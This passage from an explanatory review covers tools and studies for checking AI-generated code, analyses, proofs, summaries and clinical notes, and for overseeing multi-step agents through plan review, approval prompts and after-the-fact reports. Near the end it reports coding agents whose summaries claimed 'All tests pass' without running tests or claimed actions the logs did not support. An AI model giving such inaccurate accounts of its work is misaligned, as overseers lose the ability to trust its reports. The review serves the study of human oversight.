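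The other view groups rows that the program treats alike and shows one example from each group. For Kim's spreadsheet of 11 people, it shows Christopher, whose initials are right, as the example for nine people, and William, whose initials are missing, as the example for the other two. In a spreadsheet of 10,000 people, Kim could scroll for a long time before reaching someone without a middle name, but the grouped view would still show one.

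The software labels each value with a few simple properties, such as whether it is missing, empty, true or a positive number. If a column contains at most three different words, the software also labels which word appears. It then groups rows that have the same labels. This method can miss errors that don't affect the labels. For example, the program takes only the J from the middle names "James Robert". Kim may have wanted both initials, but this row would probably be in the same group as Christopher's, and Kim would see only Christopher's. Gordon and colleagues recommend that checking tools list the types of errors they cover, because people may otherwise rely on them too much.

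In one study, 24 spreadsheet users with varying experience used ColDeco to find faults in generated programs. They found the helper columns particularly useful but wanted to know more about how the tool chose example rows. They preferred having all the features together, which makes sense because each can reveal errors that the others hide.

### When the user sees only a description of the analysis

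Some decisions in data analysis, such as which factors to include and how to measure success, are harder to check than a column of initials. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested whether business users could judge these decisions from a written account. Ten people who worked in marketing, sales or business development read plain-language accounts of the methods and results of eight analyses of a television company's sales by Llama 3.1, an open model from 2024. They did not see the code, but the researchers had edited the accounts so that they described it accurately.

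Every task came with a warning that the AI often made mistakes, and the three participants who did best earned a bonus worth 75% of their base pay. Participants still missed many serious flaws, including some that could be spotted without technical knowledge. One task asked how much sales would rise if the company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200, but the analysis tested only $1,000. Five of the ten participants noticed this. Most also missed that an explanation of sudden sales peaks ignored holidays, although people in marketing know that holidays affect sales.

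Participants noticed faulty logic more often than missing elements. For instance, nobody pointed out additional factors that the model should have created to predict sales. Some wanted to see the data, such as a chart of the model's forecasts. One chief marketing officer complained, "we're just supposed to trust the results."

In a second survey of 18 people, Virk and Liu divided the accounts into numbered steps. Eight of the nine people who saw the pricing analysis in this form noticed that it tested only one price. When each step also came with two alternatives, only four of nine noticed. The alternatives were often technical, such as another way to measure a model's error, and may have distracted people from a simple fault. But on four of the eight tasks, people who saw alternatives found the most flaws, and those flaws weren't directly related to the alternatives. The groups were small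 and the second survey used newly generated analyses, so these comparisons are rough.

Splitting an analysis into steps helps a reader see that the program tested only one price, but not that holidays are missing. She could learn more by rerunning the analysis with a column for holidays, though these participants had only the text.

### Live values for people who can read code

Even programmers who can read code may not easily be able to tell whether it works. Suppose a biologist wants the most common pair of neighbouring letters in a DNA sequence, or the alphabetically first pair if there is a tie. In the sequence `tagtag`, the pairs `ta` and `ag` each appear twice, so the right answer is `ag`. A program that breaks ties by choosing the pair that appears first will return `ta`, and the biologist would have to count the pairs to notice the error.

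*Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) presents LEAP, an editor designed to make such errors easier to see. It offers five AI-written versions of a program. When the user previews one, boxes beside the code show the values at each line and update as she edits. In the DNA example, she would see that both pairs have a count of two. Without these boxes, she would have to decide which values to inspect, add commands to print them, run the program and match the printed values to the code.

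The researchers tested LEAP with 17 people, most of them students. Eight saw the live values, and nine used the same editor with an ordinary Run button. Each person had ten minutes to find the most common letter pair and ten minutes to calculate statistics from a table about dogs. None of the five versions of the code was correct for the letter-pair task, and two were correct for the dog task.

| | Live values (8 people) | Run button (9 people) |
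|---|---|---|
| Letter pairs: accepted a wrong program | 0 | 3 |
| Dog statistics: ran out of time before finishing the check | 0 | 3 |
| Median share of time spent reading the suggestions, letter pairs | 25% | 37% |
| Median share of time spent reading the suggestions, dog statistics | 14% | 30% |

All the failures were in the group without live values, but this is weak evidence. The difference was not statistically significant, and even if the display had no effect, the three failures on either task would all fall in that group about 12% of the time. Ferdowsi and colleagues conclude that live values can reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance, but these numbers don't support so strong a claim. The evidence that the two groups worked differently is clearer. In the dog task, people with live values spent significantly less time reading the suggestions and found the task less mentally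 demanding. In the letter task, five of the eight people with live values found the problem with ties by looking at intermediate values, compared with one person in the other group.

One of the people who accepted a wrong program believed, from a comment at the top of the code, that it resolved ties alphabetically, but it did not. Running the program on an input with a tie would have shown this, but the programmer would first have had to realise that ties mattered. Live values have the same limit, because they cover only the inputs that someone supplies. If the biologist's sequence had no ties, every box would have shown correct values.

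### Asking the user to confirm a test

A tool can also find the inputs worth checking. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes TiCoder, which finds inputs for which different versions of a program produce different outputs and asks the user what should happen.

Suppose a programmer wants a function that recognises text made of two groups of lowercase letters joined by an underscore, such as `aa_bb`. TiCoder has a model write many versions of the function and many possible tests. It runs every test on every version, then asks about the test that divides the versions most evenly. If *a* versions pass a test and *b* fail it, the test's score is

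$$\frac{\min(a,b)}{\max(a,b)}$$

A test that two of five versions pass scores 2/3, while one that all five pass scores 0. TiCoder might have the user decide whether `aa_bb_cc` should count as a match. If the user answers no, TiCoder removes every version that accepts it, then presents another test or the remaining code. The approved tests stay with the program, so the user can run them again after later changes.

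Such questions can reveal an ambiguity in a request that seemed clear. *Intent Formalization*, a 2026 paper about turning people's intentions into checks that software can run, uses the request "Find the shared elements from two lists." If one list is 1, 2, 2 and the other is 2, 2, 3, the user has to decide whether the answer should contain one 2 or two. In the paper, a user rejects a test that keeps duplicates, and TiCoder then removes the versions of the code that keep them.

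In the study by Fakhoury and colleagues, 15 people, most of them from universities, did three short tasks. For each, they had up to 15 minutes to decide which of five AI-written programs, if any, was right. Four were faulty. Each person used a different tool for each task:

| | No questions | Confirm or reject a test | Supply the right result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success, from 0 to 1 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
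| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Reported mental load, from 0 to 100 | 45 | 28 | 30 |

Success rose significantly only when people confirmed or rejected tests. Both kinds of question significantly reduced mental load, and the differences in time were not significant. The researchers chose the tests so that right answers always removed one or two faulty programs, which makes guessing easier. But a random guess is right a fifth of the time among five programs and a third of the time among three, so easier guessing probably explains only part of the rise in success from 0.40 to 0.84. The study covered three small functions, so it doesn't show how well the method works for large programs, where a single test can be hard to understand.

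People made more mistakes when they had to supply the result themselves. One function finds the smallest number missing from a list, starting from 0, so the right answer for the list 1, 2, 4, 6 is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the suggested answer confirmed it, but when TiCoder hid the answer, half the people gave 3. A wrong answer makes TiCoder discard the correct program, so the user can't recover by reading the remaining code carefully. Fakhoury and colleagues also warn that people might not have noticed the error if the model had suggested 3. They consider it essential to let users skip a question.

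The researchers then ran TiCoder on hundreds of short programming problems, with software simulating a user who always answered correctly. With a version of GPT-4 on one set of problems, the first program suggested was correct 67.1% of the time without questions, 81.6% after one question and 83.7% after five. Most of the benefit came from asking about a single well-chosen test. Real users would gain less because they sometimes answer wrongly.

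A model's program can fail tests that were included in the request, so it is still worth running them. When the researchers gave the same model all the tests they would use to mark its programs, it solved only 80.9% of the problems on its first attempt. Running the tests would have immediately revealed the other programs' failures.

TiCoder has the same weakness as semantic entropy, because both depend on disagreement between a model's outputs. If every output misreads the request in the same way, no test of that misreading will separate them, and the tool will not ask about it. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation*, a 2025 survey of AI-written tests, concludes that human review still matters wherever the purpose of a test or its expected result is uncertain. It suggests comparing two approaches, asking people a few targeted questions and having them approve every test, to see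 how many interruptions are worthwhile.

### What a Lean check guarantees

A proof can cover every possible input, whereas tests cover only the inputs that someone tries. But a long proof is hard to check by reading. Lean is a computer language in which people or AI models can write a mathematical statement and its proof. A small program called the kernel then checks each step of the proof against fixed rules of logic.

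If Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the statement follows from the definitions and basic assumptions in use, unless the kernel itself has a bug. This holds whether the proof has ten lines or 100,000, and whether a person or a model wrote it. An author can leave a gap by writing `sorry`, but Lean issues a warning, and a reader can have Lean list every assumption the proof depends on.

A reader still has to check that the formal statement means what the author intended. For example, the twin prime conjecture concerns pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13, and holds that there are infinitely many. In Lean, the statement can read:

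```
∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p > n ∧ p.Prime ∧ (p + 2).Prime
```

This means that for every whole number *n*, there is a larger prime *p* such that *p* + 2 is also prime. Mathematicians have been trying to prove it since the nineteenth century. If someone leaves out `p > n`, the statement becomes trivial, because 3 and 5 are both prime and *p* = 3 works for every *n*. Lean would correctly accept a one-line proof, and someone who saw only that the check had passed might think a model had proved the conjecture.

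The reader also needs to know how the symbols are defined. For the natural numbers (0, 1, 2, ...), Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0, because they include no negatives. A formula with a minus sign can therefore mean something different in Lean than in a textbook.

This division of work matters more as models write more mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts, many with Lean proofs. For a manuscript with a Lean proof, a mathematician can run Lean to check the proof, then compare the formal statement and its definitions with the theorem in the text. She has to make sure the Lean proof covers the whole theorem, not just one step or an easier special case. This may still take expertise, but it usually takes far less time than following the whole argument. If a manuscript has no Lean proof, she or another specialist has to read the argument.

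### Checking the specification instead

A specification is a precise statement of what an output must do. TiCoder's approved tests form a partial specification, and a Lean statement is the specification for its proof. Software can check whether an output meets its specification, so the person's work moves from the output to the specification. People can get this wrong too, as they can with a simple request for a program that sorts a list of names:

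| Specification | A faulty program that meets it |
|---|---|
| The output is in alphabetical order | Always returns an empty list |
| The output is in alphabetical order and includes every name in the input | Returns every name twice |
| The output is in alphabetical order and includes each name exactly as often as the input does | None |

A proof that a program meets the first specification would be valid but nearly useless. Someone who can't read the program can still understand all three sentences, but she has to notice that the first two lack a condition. The tests in METR's study of programming patches were also incomplete specifications, so a patch could pass them and still be unacceptable to maintainers.

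Checking a specification instead of the output saves time when the specification is much shorter, as a theorem usually is compared with its proof. It saves less when the specification has to be very detailed, or when people find out what they want only by looking at results. For example, Kim didn't think about missing middle names until ColDeco showed William Smith's empty cell. Fixing the program to give him the initials WS would be easy, but only Kim can decide whether a two-letter identifier is acceptable.

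## How can a person see what an output left out?

ColDeco could show Kim that some people had no initials because the spreadsheet had a row for every person, so each missing result left an empty cell. But a summary that leaves out a drug reaction has no visible gap, and the remaining sentences still read smoothly. Gu, Arawjo and colleagues (2024) point out in *An AI-Resilient Text Rendering Technique for Reading and Skimming Documents* that readers can be sure of finding every omission only by reading the whole original. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) describes the same problem in notes that AI writes from a recorded consultation. A doctor can delete a wrong statement when she sees it, but to find a missing one she has to reconstruct the consultation from memory, which a colleague who wasn't in the room can't do.

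A summary is also supposed to leave most things out, so a list of everything missing would be nearly as long as the source. Which omissions matter depends only on the reader's purpose. The doctor who wanted to know about chronic conditions didn't need the drug reaction that the summary left out.

People may not always be worse at catching omissions than false statements. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports that physicians in the experiment by Biro and colleagues caught the two at about the same rate. But a physician may know roughly what a message to a patient should contain, which is harder to know for a summary of an unfamiliar record.

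Material missing from a summary is still in the source, where software can search for it. A list of ideas, such as ways a city could spend its money, can't be checked this way because nobody has a complete list to compare it with.

### Looking through what a summary dropped

Suppose a teacher gets ten comments on a course. Three praise the problem sets, three say the lectures went too fast, and two complain that the room was cold. One student wanted the lecture slides before class, and another says the slides don't work with a screen reader. A model summarises the comments in two sentences: "Students found the problem sets useful. Several thought the lectures went too fast."

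The summary is accurate and covers six of the ten comments, but it leaves out the only one from a student who can't use the course materials. The teacher could easily read ten comments herself, but she probably couldn't read a thousand.

Doshi-Velez and Glassman propose several ways to look through the remainder but tested none of them with users. The software must first identify the remainder. If the summary is made of sentences copied from the source, the remainder is everything it didn't copy. If a model wrote new sentences, the software has to determine which comments they cover, and it might count a comment about lecture slides as covered by the sentence about lectures.

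The simplest proposal is to summarise what the first summary left out, but the second summary can omit a rare point again because it also favours common ones. The four missing comments might become "Some students found the room cold and had requests about the slides," which still doesn't mention the screen reader.

Software could instead group similar comments and let the teacher read them one group at a time. Here it would probably make one group about the room and one about slides. She would find the mention of the screen reader if she opened the second group, but a label such as "Requests about slides" gives her little reason to open it.

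A third proposal is to arrange the comments by how they vary. It draws on Variation Theory, an account of how people learn a concept by seeing what changes between examples and what stays the same. The software might show the remainder like this:

| Comment | Subject | Effect on the student |
|---|---|---|
| The room was cold. | Room | Discomfort |
| It was too cold to concentrate. | Room | Discomfort |
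| I'd have liked the lecture slides before class. | Slides | Inconvenience |
| The lecture slides don't work with my screen reader. | Slides | Cannot use them |

The accessibility problem is obvious in the last column but not visible in the "Subject" column. If the software sorts only by subject, it helps the teacher no more than the groups do. Doshi-Velez and Glassman warn that both methods can fix people's attention on differences that don't matter for their task.

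The teacher could also sort the missing comments by frequency. Listing the most common first would put the cold room at the top, and listing the rarest first would put the two comments about slides there. Listing the rarest first works well for ten comments, but a thousand might include hundreds that only one person made, most of them trivial.

Sorting by distance from the summary puts the comments least related to it first. This should help when the summary has missed a whole topic. But both comments about slides mention lectures, as the summary does, so a comment about the cold room would probably come first again.

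Doshi-Velez and Glassman also suggest using common tasks as a guide to what people may be missing. A tool for summarizing course comments could always check for accessibility problems, which would catch the comment about the screen reader. The teacher's best chance of finding needs that nobody foresaw is probably to switch between several of these views, since they don't all leave out the same comments.

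### Dimming text without removing it

Another approach is to keep the whole document and make the less important words paler. Gu and colleagues built a tool for this called Grammar-Preserving Text Saliency Modulation, or GP-TSM. It works on one paragraph at a time:

1. The software asks GPT-4 eight times to delete words that add little to the meaning, and restores any words the model changed.
2. It scores the eight shortened versions on how well they keep the meaning, their length, their grammar and how little the model rewrote, and keeps the best.
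3. It repeats the process on the shortened version until the model finds nothing more to cut.
4. It displays the original paragraph, with the words cut first in the lightest grey and the words never cut in black.

For example, a sentence from a patient's record might shrink like this:

| Stage | Text that remains |
|---|---|
| Original | The patient came for a routine review, feels well, and mentioned a rash after taking amoxicillin eleven years ago. |
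| After one round | The patient came for a review, feels well, and mentioned a rash after taking amoxicillin. |
| After two rounds | The patient feels well. |

A summary based on the last line would leave out the rash. With GP-TSM, the prescribing doctor would see the whole original sentence, with the words about the rash in grey. The model would still have ranked the rash as less important than it is to her, but she could read those words and disagree.

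Gu and colleagues tested GP-TSM with 18 people, who read passages of about 450 words from a graduate admissions exam and answered four questions on each. People scored significantly higher with GP-TSM than with plain text, and took an average of 8.1 minutes instead of 9.25. With a simpler method that dimmed the most common words, they scored lower than with plain text, so it matters which words a tool dims.

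The study didn't compare GP-TSM with a summary or measure whether participants noticed important details that the model had dimmed. Participants also knew from the exam questions what to look for. One liked being able to "easily skip over and ignore words that were grayed out", but a doctor who skipped the dimmed mention of the rash would miss it, just as if the tool had deleted it.

An earlier study, with 18 different participants and a person correcting the model's cuts, included a version with a slider that could hide the grey text completely. With the slider, people answered on average about 0.75 more questions out of four than with plain text. The researchers dropped the slider partly because readers can't notice a bad cut when the text is hidden. That reason is sensible, but neither study tested it.

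Dimming also saves much less time than a summary. It saved about 12% in the main study, and at that rate the doctor would still need almost nine hours for a record that normally takes ten to read. Dimming seems better suited to a contract or a long letter that someone has to read anyway.

In *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing* (Swoopes, Gu and Glassman, 2025), 22 legal professionals saw a live demonstration of GP-TSM and two other prototypes. Of the 14 who compared GP-TSM with AI summaries, ten preferred GP-TSM and four preferred summaries. One of the ten said of summaries, "I don't know what got left out." One of the four found GP-TSM's grey words hard to ignore and kept trying to read everything.

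Many lawyers worried about missing small words. The meaning of a contract can depend on "at least", or on the difference between "must" and "may", and a reader who skims the black text could miss them. One lawyer called the tool "totally useless" because lawyers have to read every word. The lawyers were responding to a demonstration on research papers, and one of the two interviewers had helped develop the tool. Their opinions show that some lawyers want to keep the source in view, but not that doing so would help them catch more omissions.

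AbstractExplorer, another of the prototypes, lines up sentences that play the same role in different documents. One participant wanted it to flag unusual contract clauses. Such a tool might also show what a document itself lacks, which dimming can't do. If 19 of 20 leases have a clause about repairs, lining up their clauses would leave a visible gap for the twentieth.

### How often AI-written notes leave things out

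The best figures on omissions come from research on AI scribes, programs that listen to a medical consultation and draft the note. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) put 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. One AI model searched the notes for possible errors, and two models then tried to refute each one. By this method, 31.3% of the notes had at least one error and 15.4% had an omission. Two clinicians reviewed samples of the confirmed errors and upheld 32 of 33.

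Fox and colleagues cite a similar rate from a pilot by Taylor and colleagues, in which physicians checked 356 AI drafts of their own notes and reported accidental omissions in 18%. These physicians had been at the consultations, so they could compare the drafts with what they remembered.

The rates depend heavily on what counts as an error. When Fox and colleagues reviewed a fifth of the notes again, they confirmed 9.3% of the suspected errors under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. Omissions are especially hard to agree on. Under the strict instruction, 32.2% of suspected wrong doses were confirmed, but only 6.1% of suspected omissions. Anyone can compare a dose with the transcript, but to call something an omission, a reviewer has to decide that it belonged in the note. This difficulty may help explain why omissions made up 23.1% of the errors in this study and between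 54% and 86% in earlier audits by human reviewers.

Error rates also depend on what they are a percentage of. In a study by Asgari and colleagues, which both 2026 papers cite, doctors found invented content in 1.47% of the sentences in AI-written notes, while 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts contained something the notes had wrongly left out. A transcript usually has more sentences than its note, so omissions probably outnumbered inventions by more than these percentages suggest.

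Omissions seem to be rarer when an AI scribe has a fixed set of details to record. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe that used video as well as sound got 46 of 2,160 details wrong in simulated medication histories, and only ten of those errors were omissions. Another error recorded a prawn allergy as "nil known". The researchers counted this as incorrect content, but it also left out the allergy and could lead a reader to believe the patient had none.

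Overall ratings can hide omissions. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six scribes for primary care and found that each deleted words or omitted something at least once, yet it rated the medical notes from all six good or excellent.

None of these rates measures how often AI leaves things out of meeting summaries. Clinical notes have a conventional structure and a fairly stable purpose, but readers of meeting minutes may each want something different. Doshi-Velez and Glassman worry that automated minutes will drop minority views, which are then lost to everyone who reads only the minutes, but they give no figures.

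### Asking a second model what is missing

A hospital could have a second model compare each note with the transcript. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested eight ways of prompting a model to do this, using pairs of notes that were identical except for one error. When the error was an added or altered fact, the model rated the faulty note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. When the error was a missing fact, it did so in 50% to 63% of pairs, and guessing would give 50%.

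In practice, the model would judge only one note at a time. When the researchers asked for a yes-or-no verdict on both accuracy and completeness, it flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with an omission but also 32% of the complete ones. The researchers suggest that omissions are harder to detect than false statements because the note contains no statement for the model to look up in the transcript.

The model did better when it had a list to work through. In one method, it first listed the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, then checked whether each fact was in the note. This method flagged 24.6% of notes with an omission and 2.7% of complete notes. Another method, which combined both steps in a single prompt, flagged 36.9% of notes with an omission and 6.2% of complete notes.

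Suppose a hospital used the second method on 1,000 notes, and 154 of them had an omission, the same rate as in the study of three scribes. The method would flag about 57 of the notes with omissions and 52 of the complete ones. About half of the flagged notes would have a real omission, so checking them is probably worth a clinician's time. But 97 of the 891 unflagged notes would still have an omission. That is 11%, not much lower than the 15% before the check, so she can conclude very little from the absence of a flag. These numbers are only a rough guide, since the researchers found that the settings from their test didn't carry over to real scribes' notes.

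The tool also has to separate important facts from minor ones. A cruder version checked about 62 facts per consultation and flagged 98.7% of complete notes, because no real note includes every fact. When two models graded how important each fact was, their agreement was only 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Written grading rules raised it to 0.66. Such rules can specify what a clinical note should normally contain, but not what a particular doctor will need to know later.

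An alert from the first method names the missing fact, so a clinician can look it up quickly. The study didn't test whether clinicians who receive these alerts catch more omissions. A physician who co-wrote the study reviewed ten notes on which this method and an ordinary AI judge disagreed, without knowing which judgment came from which, and agreed with the method on all ten. This is encouraging, but the sample is small and the team also runs an AI judge of its own.

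### Gaps in a list of ideas

Suppose a city lets residents propose how to spend some of its budget, and someone asks a model for ten ideas. There is no transcript to check them against. Doshi-Velez and Glassman suggest sorting the ideas into categories, such as cost, risk or the people who would benefit, to show which kinds are missing. They haven't tested this with users either. A tool might count the ten ideas like this:

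| | Cyclists | Drivers | Schoolchildren |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $20,000 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| $20,000 or more | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The zero might prompt her to think of a cheap idea for schoolchildren, such as paying someone to help them cross a busy road. But the table has no column for wheelchair users, so it would not show that they are missing.

The tool could also show what all the ideas have in common. If all ten involve building something, she might think of one that doesn't, such as longer library hours. A person or a model still has to identify the common feature.

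A more mathematical proposal uses embeddings, the lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. If the ten ideas have embeddings *e*₁ to *e*₁₀, the software can combine them with different weights:

$$e = w_1e_1 + w_2e_2 + \dots + w_{10}e_{10}$$

Doshi-Velez and Glassman suggest looking for combinations that don't match any idea on the list. For example, a point halfway between the embeddings of a cycle lane and a playground might correspond to a place where children can learn to ride. To turn the point into an idea, the software could generate a few hundred more ideas and show the one whose embedding is closest. Some points won't correspond to any sensible idea.

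The method is also better at filling gaps between existing ideas than at finding new kinds of ideas. If each embedding has 1,000 numbers, combinations of ten ideas cover at most ten of the 1,000 independent directions in which ideas can differ. The idea of longer library hours might lie almost entirely in the other 990. Doshi-Velez and Glassman want users to be able to steer the embeddings, since the differences the embeddings capture may not be the ones the user cares about.

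Asking the same model for more ideas may not help much if it keeps repeating the same few. In tests by Reif and colleagues, for example, one model kept choosing Zeus. That task was very short, so it doesn't show how narrow a model's ideas for a city budget would be.

### Whose views are missing

A summary can cover every topic and still leave out what some people said. Doshi-Velez and Glassman give the example of a tool that summarises students' comments during a class and may favour students majoring in the subject. They suggest that software could sort comments by the writer's likely culture or political leaning, perhaps based on writing style, and then show which groups the summary represents. This proposal also hasn't been tested with users, and they point out that the sorting will often be wrong, because people in the same community don't all write alike and a comment may give no sign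 of the writer's race or gender.

Errors like these matter most for small groups. Suppose 50 of 1,000 comments come from members of a minority, and a classifier labels 90% of each group's comments correctly. It would identify 45 of the minority's comments, but it would also attribute 95 comments by other people to the minority. A summary could then seem to represent the minority while quoting mostly people outside it.

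The organisers could ask people which groups they belong to instead of guessing. That would be more accurate, but in a small class it could reveal who wrote an anonymous comment. The organisers would also need to know which groups matter, and these differ between a classroom and a city budget.

Neither approach can recover the views of people who never wrote anything. A student who dropped the course in its second week because the slides didn't work with a screen reader may never have received the feedback form.

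## How can people check work that an agent did in many steps?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, sometimes for hours. It can search the web, run programs and edit files, then read the results and choose its next action. The agent's report can leave out decisions it made along the way, just as a summary can leave out part of a document.

Suppose an analyst gives an agent a spreadsheet of a company's 200 shops and asks for a report on last year's sales. The agent takes 20 steps. In step 3 it cleans the data with one line of Python:

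```
df = df.dropna()
```

This deletes every row with a blank in any column. Forty older shops have no entry for floor area, so it drops them from the analysis, even though their sales figures are complete.

| | Shops | Sales in 2024 | Sales in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shops still in the data | 160 | $160 million | $176 million | +10% |
| Shops lost in step 3 | 40 | $40 million | $32 million | −20% |
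| All shops | 200 | $200 million | $208 million | +4% |

The report gives sales growth as 10%, but the true figure is 4%. Steps 4 to 20 contain no new mistakes. The agent calculates the growth correctly, draws accurate charts and explains the strong year clearly, but it does all this with data from the wrong 160 shops. The charts match the calculations, so the analyst won't find the error by comparing them.

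A person could read the record of every step, but such records are long. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) reports a median of 59 actions per session across 5,851 sessions with coding agents. The paper also cites interviews in which 17 developers said they relied on spot checks and rules of thumb, not full reviews. So it matters where in the process people look and what the software shows them there.

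### Before: reviewing the plan

Some agents write a plan and wait for approval. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype from Microsoft that browses the web, runs code and handles files. It first lists the steps it plans to take in plain language. The user can edit the list or ask for changes in a message, and the agent starts only when she accepts the plan. Mozannar and colleagues argue that a misunderstanding is much easier to fix at this point than after the agent has worked for hours. The user can also add her own knowledge to the plan. For example, if the agent plans to look for a laptop charger on Amazon, she can send it to the manufacturer's site instead.

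The analyst learns nothing about the missing shops if step 3 of her plan is "Clean the data", but if it is "Delete rows with missing values", she can ask which rows those are. The agent may not be able to answer yet, because it may have written the plan before opening the file.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested plan review with 248 people and an assistant built on GPT-3.5, now an old model. The six simulated tasks included paying a credit card bill, booking a television repair and planning a trip to Japan. Three of the plans had faults. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action as the assistant carried it out, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

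Taking part helped people fix faulty plans and actions, and the assistant then did better. But it didn't make them better at judging when to trust the assistant. He et al. think that plausible plans misled people. The format of the plans could have contributed to this, because the assistant turned each main step into a single action. If a plan put two currency exchanges into one step, it would look correct, but the assistant might make only one of them. Participants had instructions about this, but an ordinary user wouldn't know it.

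Taking part also required more mental effort and made people less confident in their decisions. In some tasks, their edits made the plan worse. He and colleagues therefore advise against involving users to the same extent in every task.

Approving an agent's plan doesn't amount to approving its work, because even a good plan describes only the planned actions. In the 2,646 sessions where Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could compare a plan with the actions that followed, agents skipped about 28% of what they had planned, on average. This isn't necessarily bad, since an agent gets new information as it works. Developers were no more likely to change an agent's code afterwards when the agent had departed further from its plan.

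### During: questions and approvals

Users of Magentic-UI can watch the agent work, pause it, or take over its browser, and the agent can ask them for help. The developers wanted it to interrupt as little as possible, so they told it to ask only after its own attempts had failed. They chose this rule by testing the system informally, because nobody has a clear measure of when an interruption is worthwhile.

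Under that rule, the agent would not ask the analyst about the 40 shops, because the line that deletes them runs without an error and the agent detects no failure.

An approval prompt, in which the agent shows a command and waits for a yes or no, is more likely to get the analyst's attention. If the prompt contains `df = df.dropna()` and she reads Python, she might wonder how many rows the command will delete. The prompt can't show that number unless the software has done a trial run of the command first. If the agent puts the line in a long program, she would have to find it among many others.

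Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests to run a command or take a similar action but reject 39% of the plans it presents. This suggests that people examine plans more closely, although they may reject a plan simply because they want something else. The 97% approval rate isn't by itself evidence of carelessness, because most commands are safe.

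Better evidence comes from an Anthropic experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for.

| | Dangerous commands stopped |
|---|---|
| All testers | 13.6% |
| Testers early in a session | about 17% |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | about 5% |
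| Anthropic's automatic check, on the same commands | 89% |

People call the fall from 17% to 5% approval fatigue. It also fits the research on rare targets, since each tester saw one dangerous command among many harmless ones. The rates may be low partly because the testers had no code of their own to lose. Anthropic also published the experiment to support a product change it made in August 2026, when the automatic check replaced prompts as the default for many customers. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers, they would miss more than half.

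The automatic check wouldn't help the analyst much. Anthropic designed it to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. Leaving 40 shops out of a calculation is none of these, since the original spreadsheet stays intact. The 89% measures protection from damage, not whether a report is right.

Many users stop approving steps one by one. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports on an Anthropic study in which new users of Claude Code let it work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Users gave it more freedom as they gained experience, but they didn't intervene much more often. They may have learned which tasks it can safely do unsupervised. The figures can't show whether users intervened at the right moments.

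### After: summaries, comparisons and evidence

When the agent finishes, the analyst could look at several kinds of record. They would show her very different things about step 3:

| Record | What it might contain |
|---|---|
| The agent's summary | "Cleaned the data and calculated growth by region." |
| A comparison of the files before and after | An unchanged spreadsheet and a new program with `df.dropna()` in it |
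| A comparison of the data before and after each step | 200 rows before step 3, 160 rows after it |
| The evidence for the 10% | A total for 160 shops |
| A list of assumptions | "Left out shops with missing values." |

The change in the number of rows is the easiest to notice, and she doesn't need to read code to understand it. Software could also give a warning whenever a step removes rows, using an executable check like those programmers use. She would notice the problem from the total for 160 shops only if she remembered that the company has 200. Comparing files, as programmers routinely do, would mislead someone who looked only at the spreadsheet, because the agent deleted the rows from its working copy.

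Most people start with the agent's summary of its own work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared such summaries with the software's log of what the agents had done. A summary typically made four claims, which on average referred to about 9% of the agent's actions. Leaving actions out isn't a fault in itself, since readers don't need to hear about every file an agent opened. But the share left out gives almost no warning that the code will need changes. In sessions where developers later changed or removed some of the agent's code, the summaries left out only 1.6 percentage points more of the actions than in other sessions.

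Some summaries also included results that the agent had not checked. One read "All tests pass", but the agent had only searched the test files and never run them. According to another, the agent had created a proposal to change a project's code, but the log showed only that it had inspected a run of the project's automated checks and read some files. The researchers read the logs for 99 claims that simple matching rules could not classify and found support for 36. They picked these claims to test their software, so the figure doesn't show how often summaries in general are wrong. They suggest that a tool should link every claimed result to the action that verified it and mark any claim without one.

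A summary can also hide a change of plan. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its summary resembled the plan and the less it resembled the actions. The measure of resemblance is rough, because it sorts actions into six types, such as reading and writing, and most summaries contain only a few claims. This result doesn't show that the summaries were false, but it is a reason not to check an agent's summary against its plan, because the two can agree while both differ from what the agent did.

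### Better displays of the steps

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a better display would help, in three studies at a large technology company with 12 people in each.

In the first, participants used Magentic-UI's normal display, which lists every action with summaries and screenshots. One task was to find out how much a family that visits the Seattle Aquarium four times a year would save by buying annual passes. Ten of the twelve completed attempts were wrong. Most often, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Participants noticed this in three of the six cases. As with the missing shops, the agent made a reasonable-looking choice to get past a gap in the data and carried on.

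For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A written justification linked its statements to marked screenshots. The last display listed the requirements for the answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, followed by the agent's assumptions. Participants judged finished answers to research questions and could open the full record at any time.

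| | Flowchart | Linked justification | Requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Right answers accepted | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time per answer | 6.5 minutes | 6.5 minutes | 8.7 minutes |

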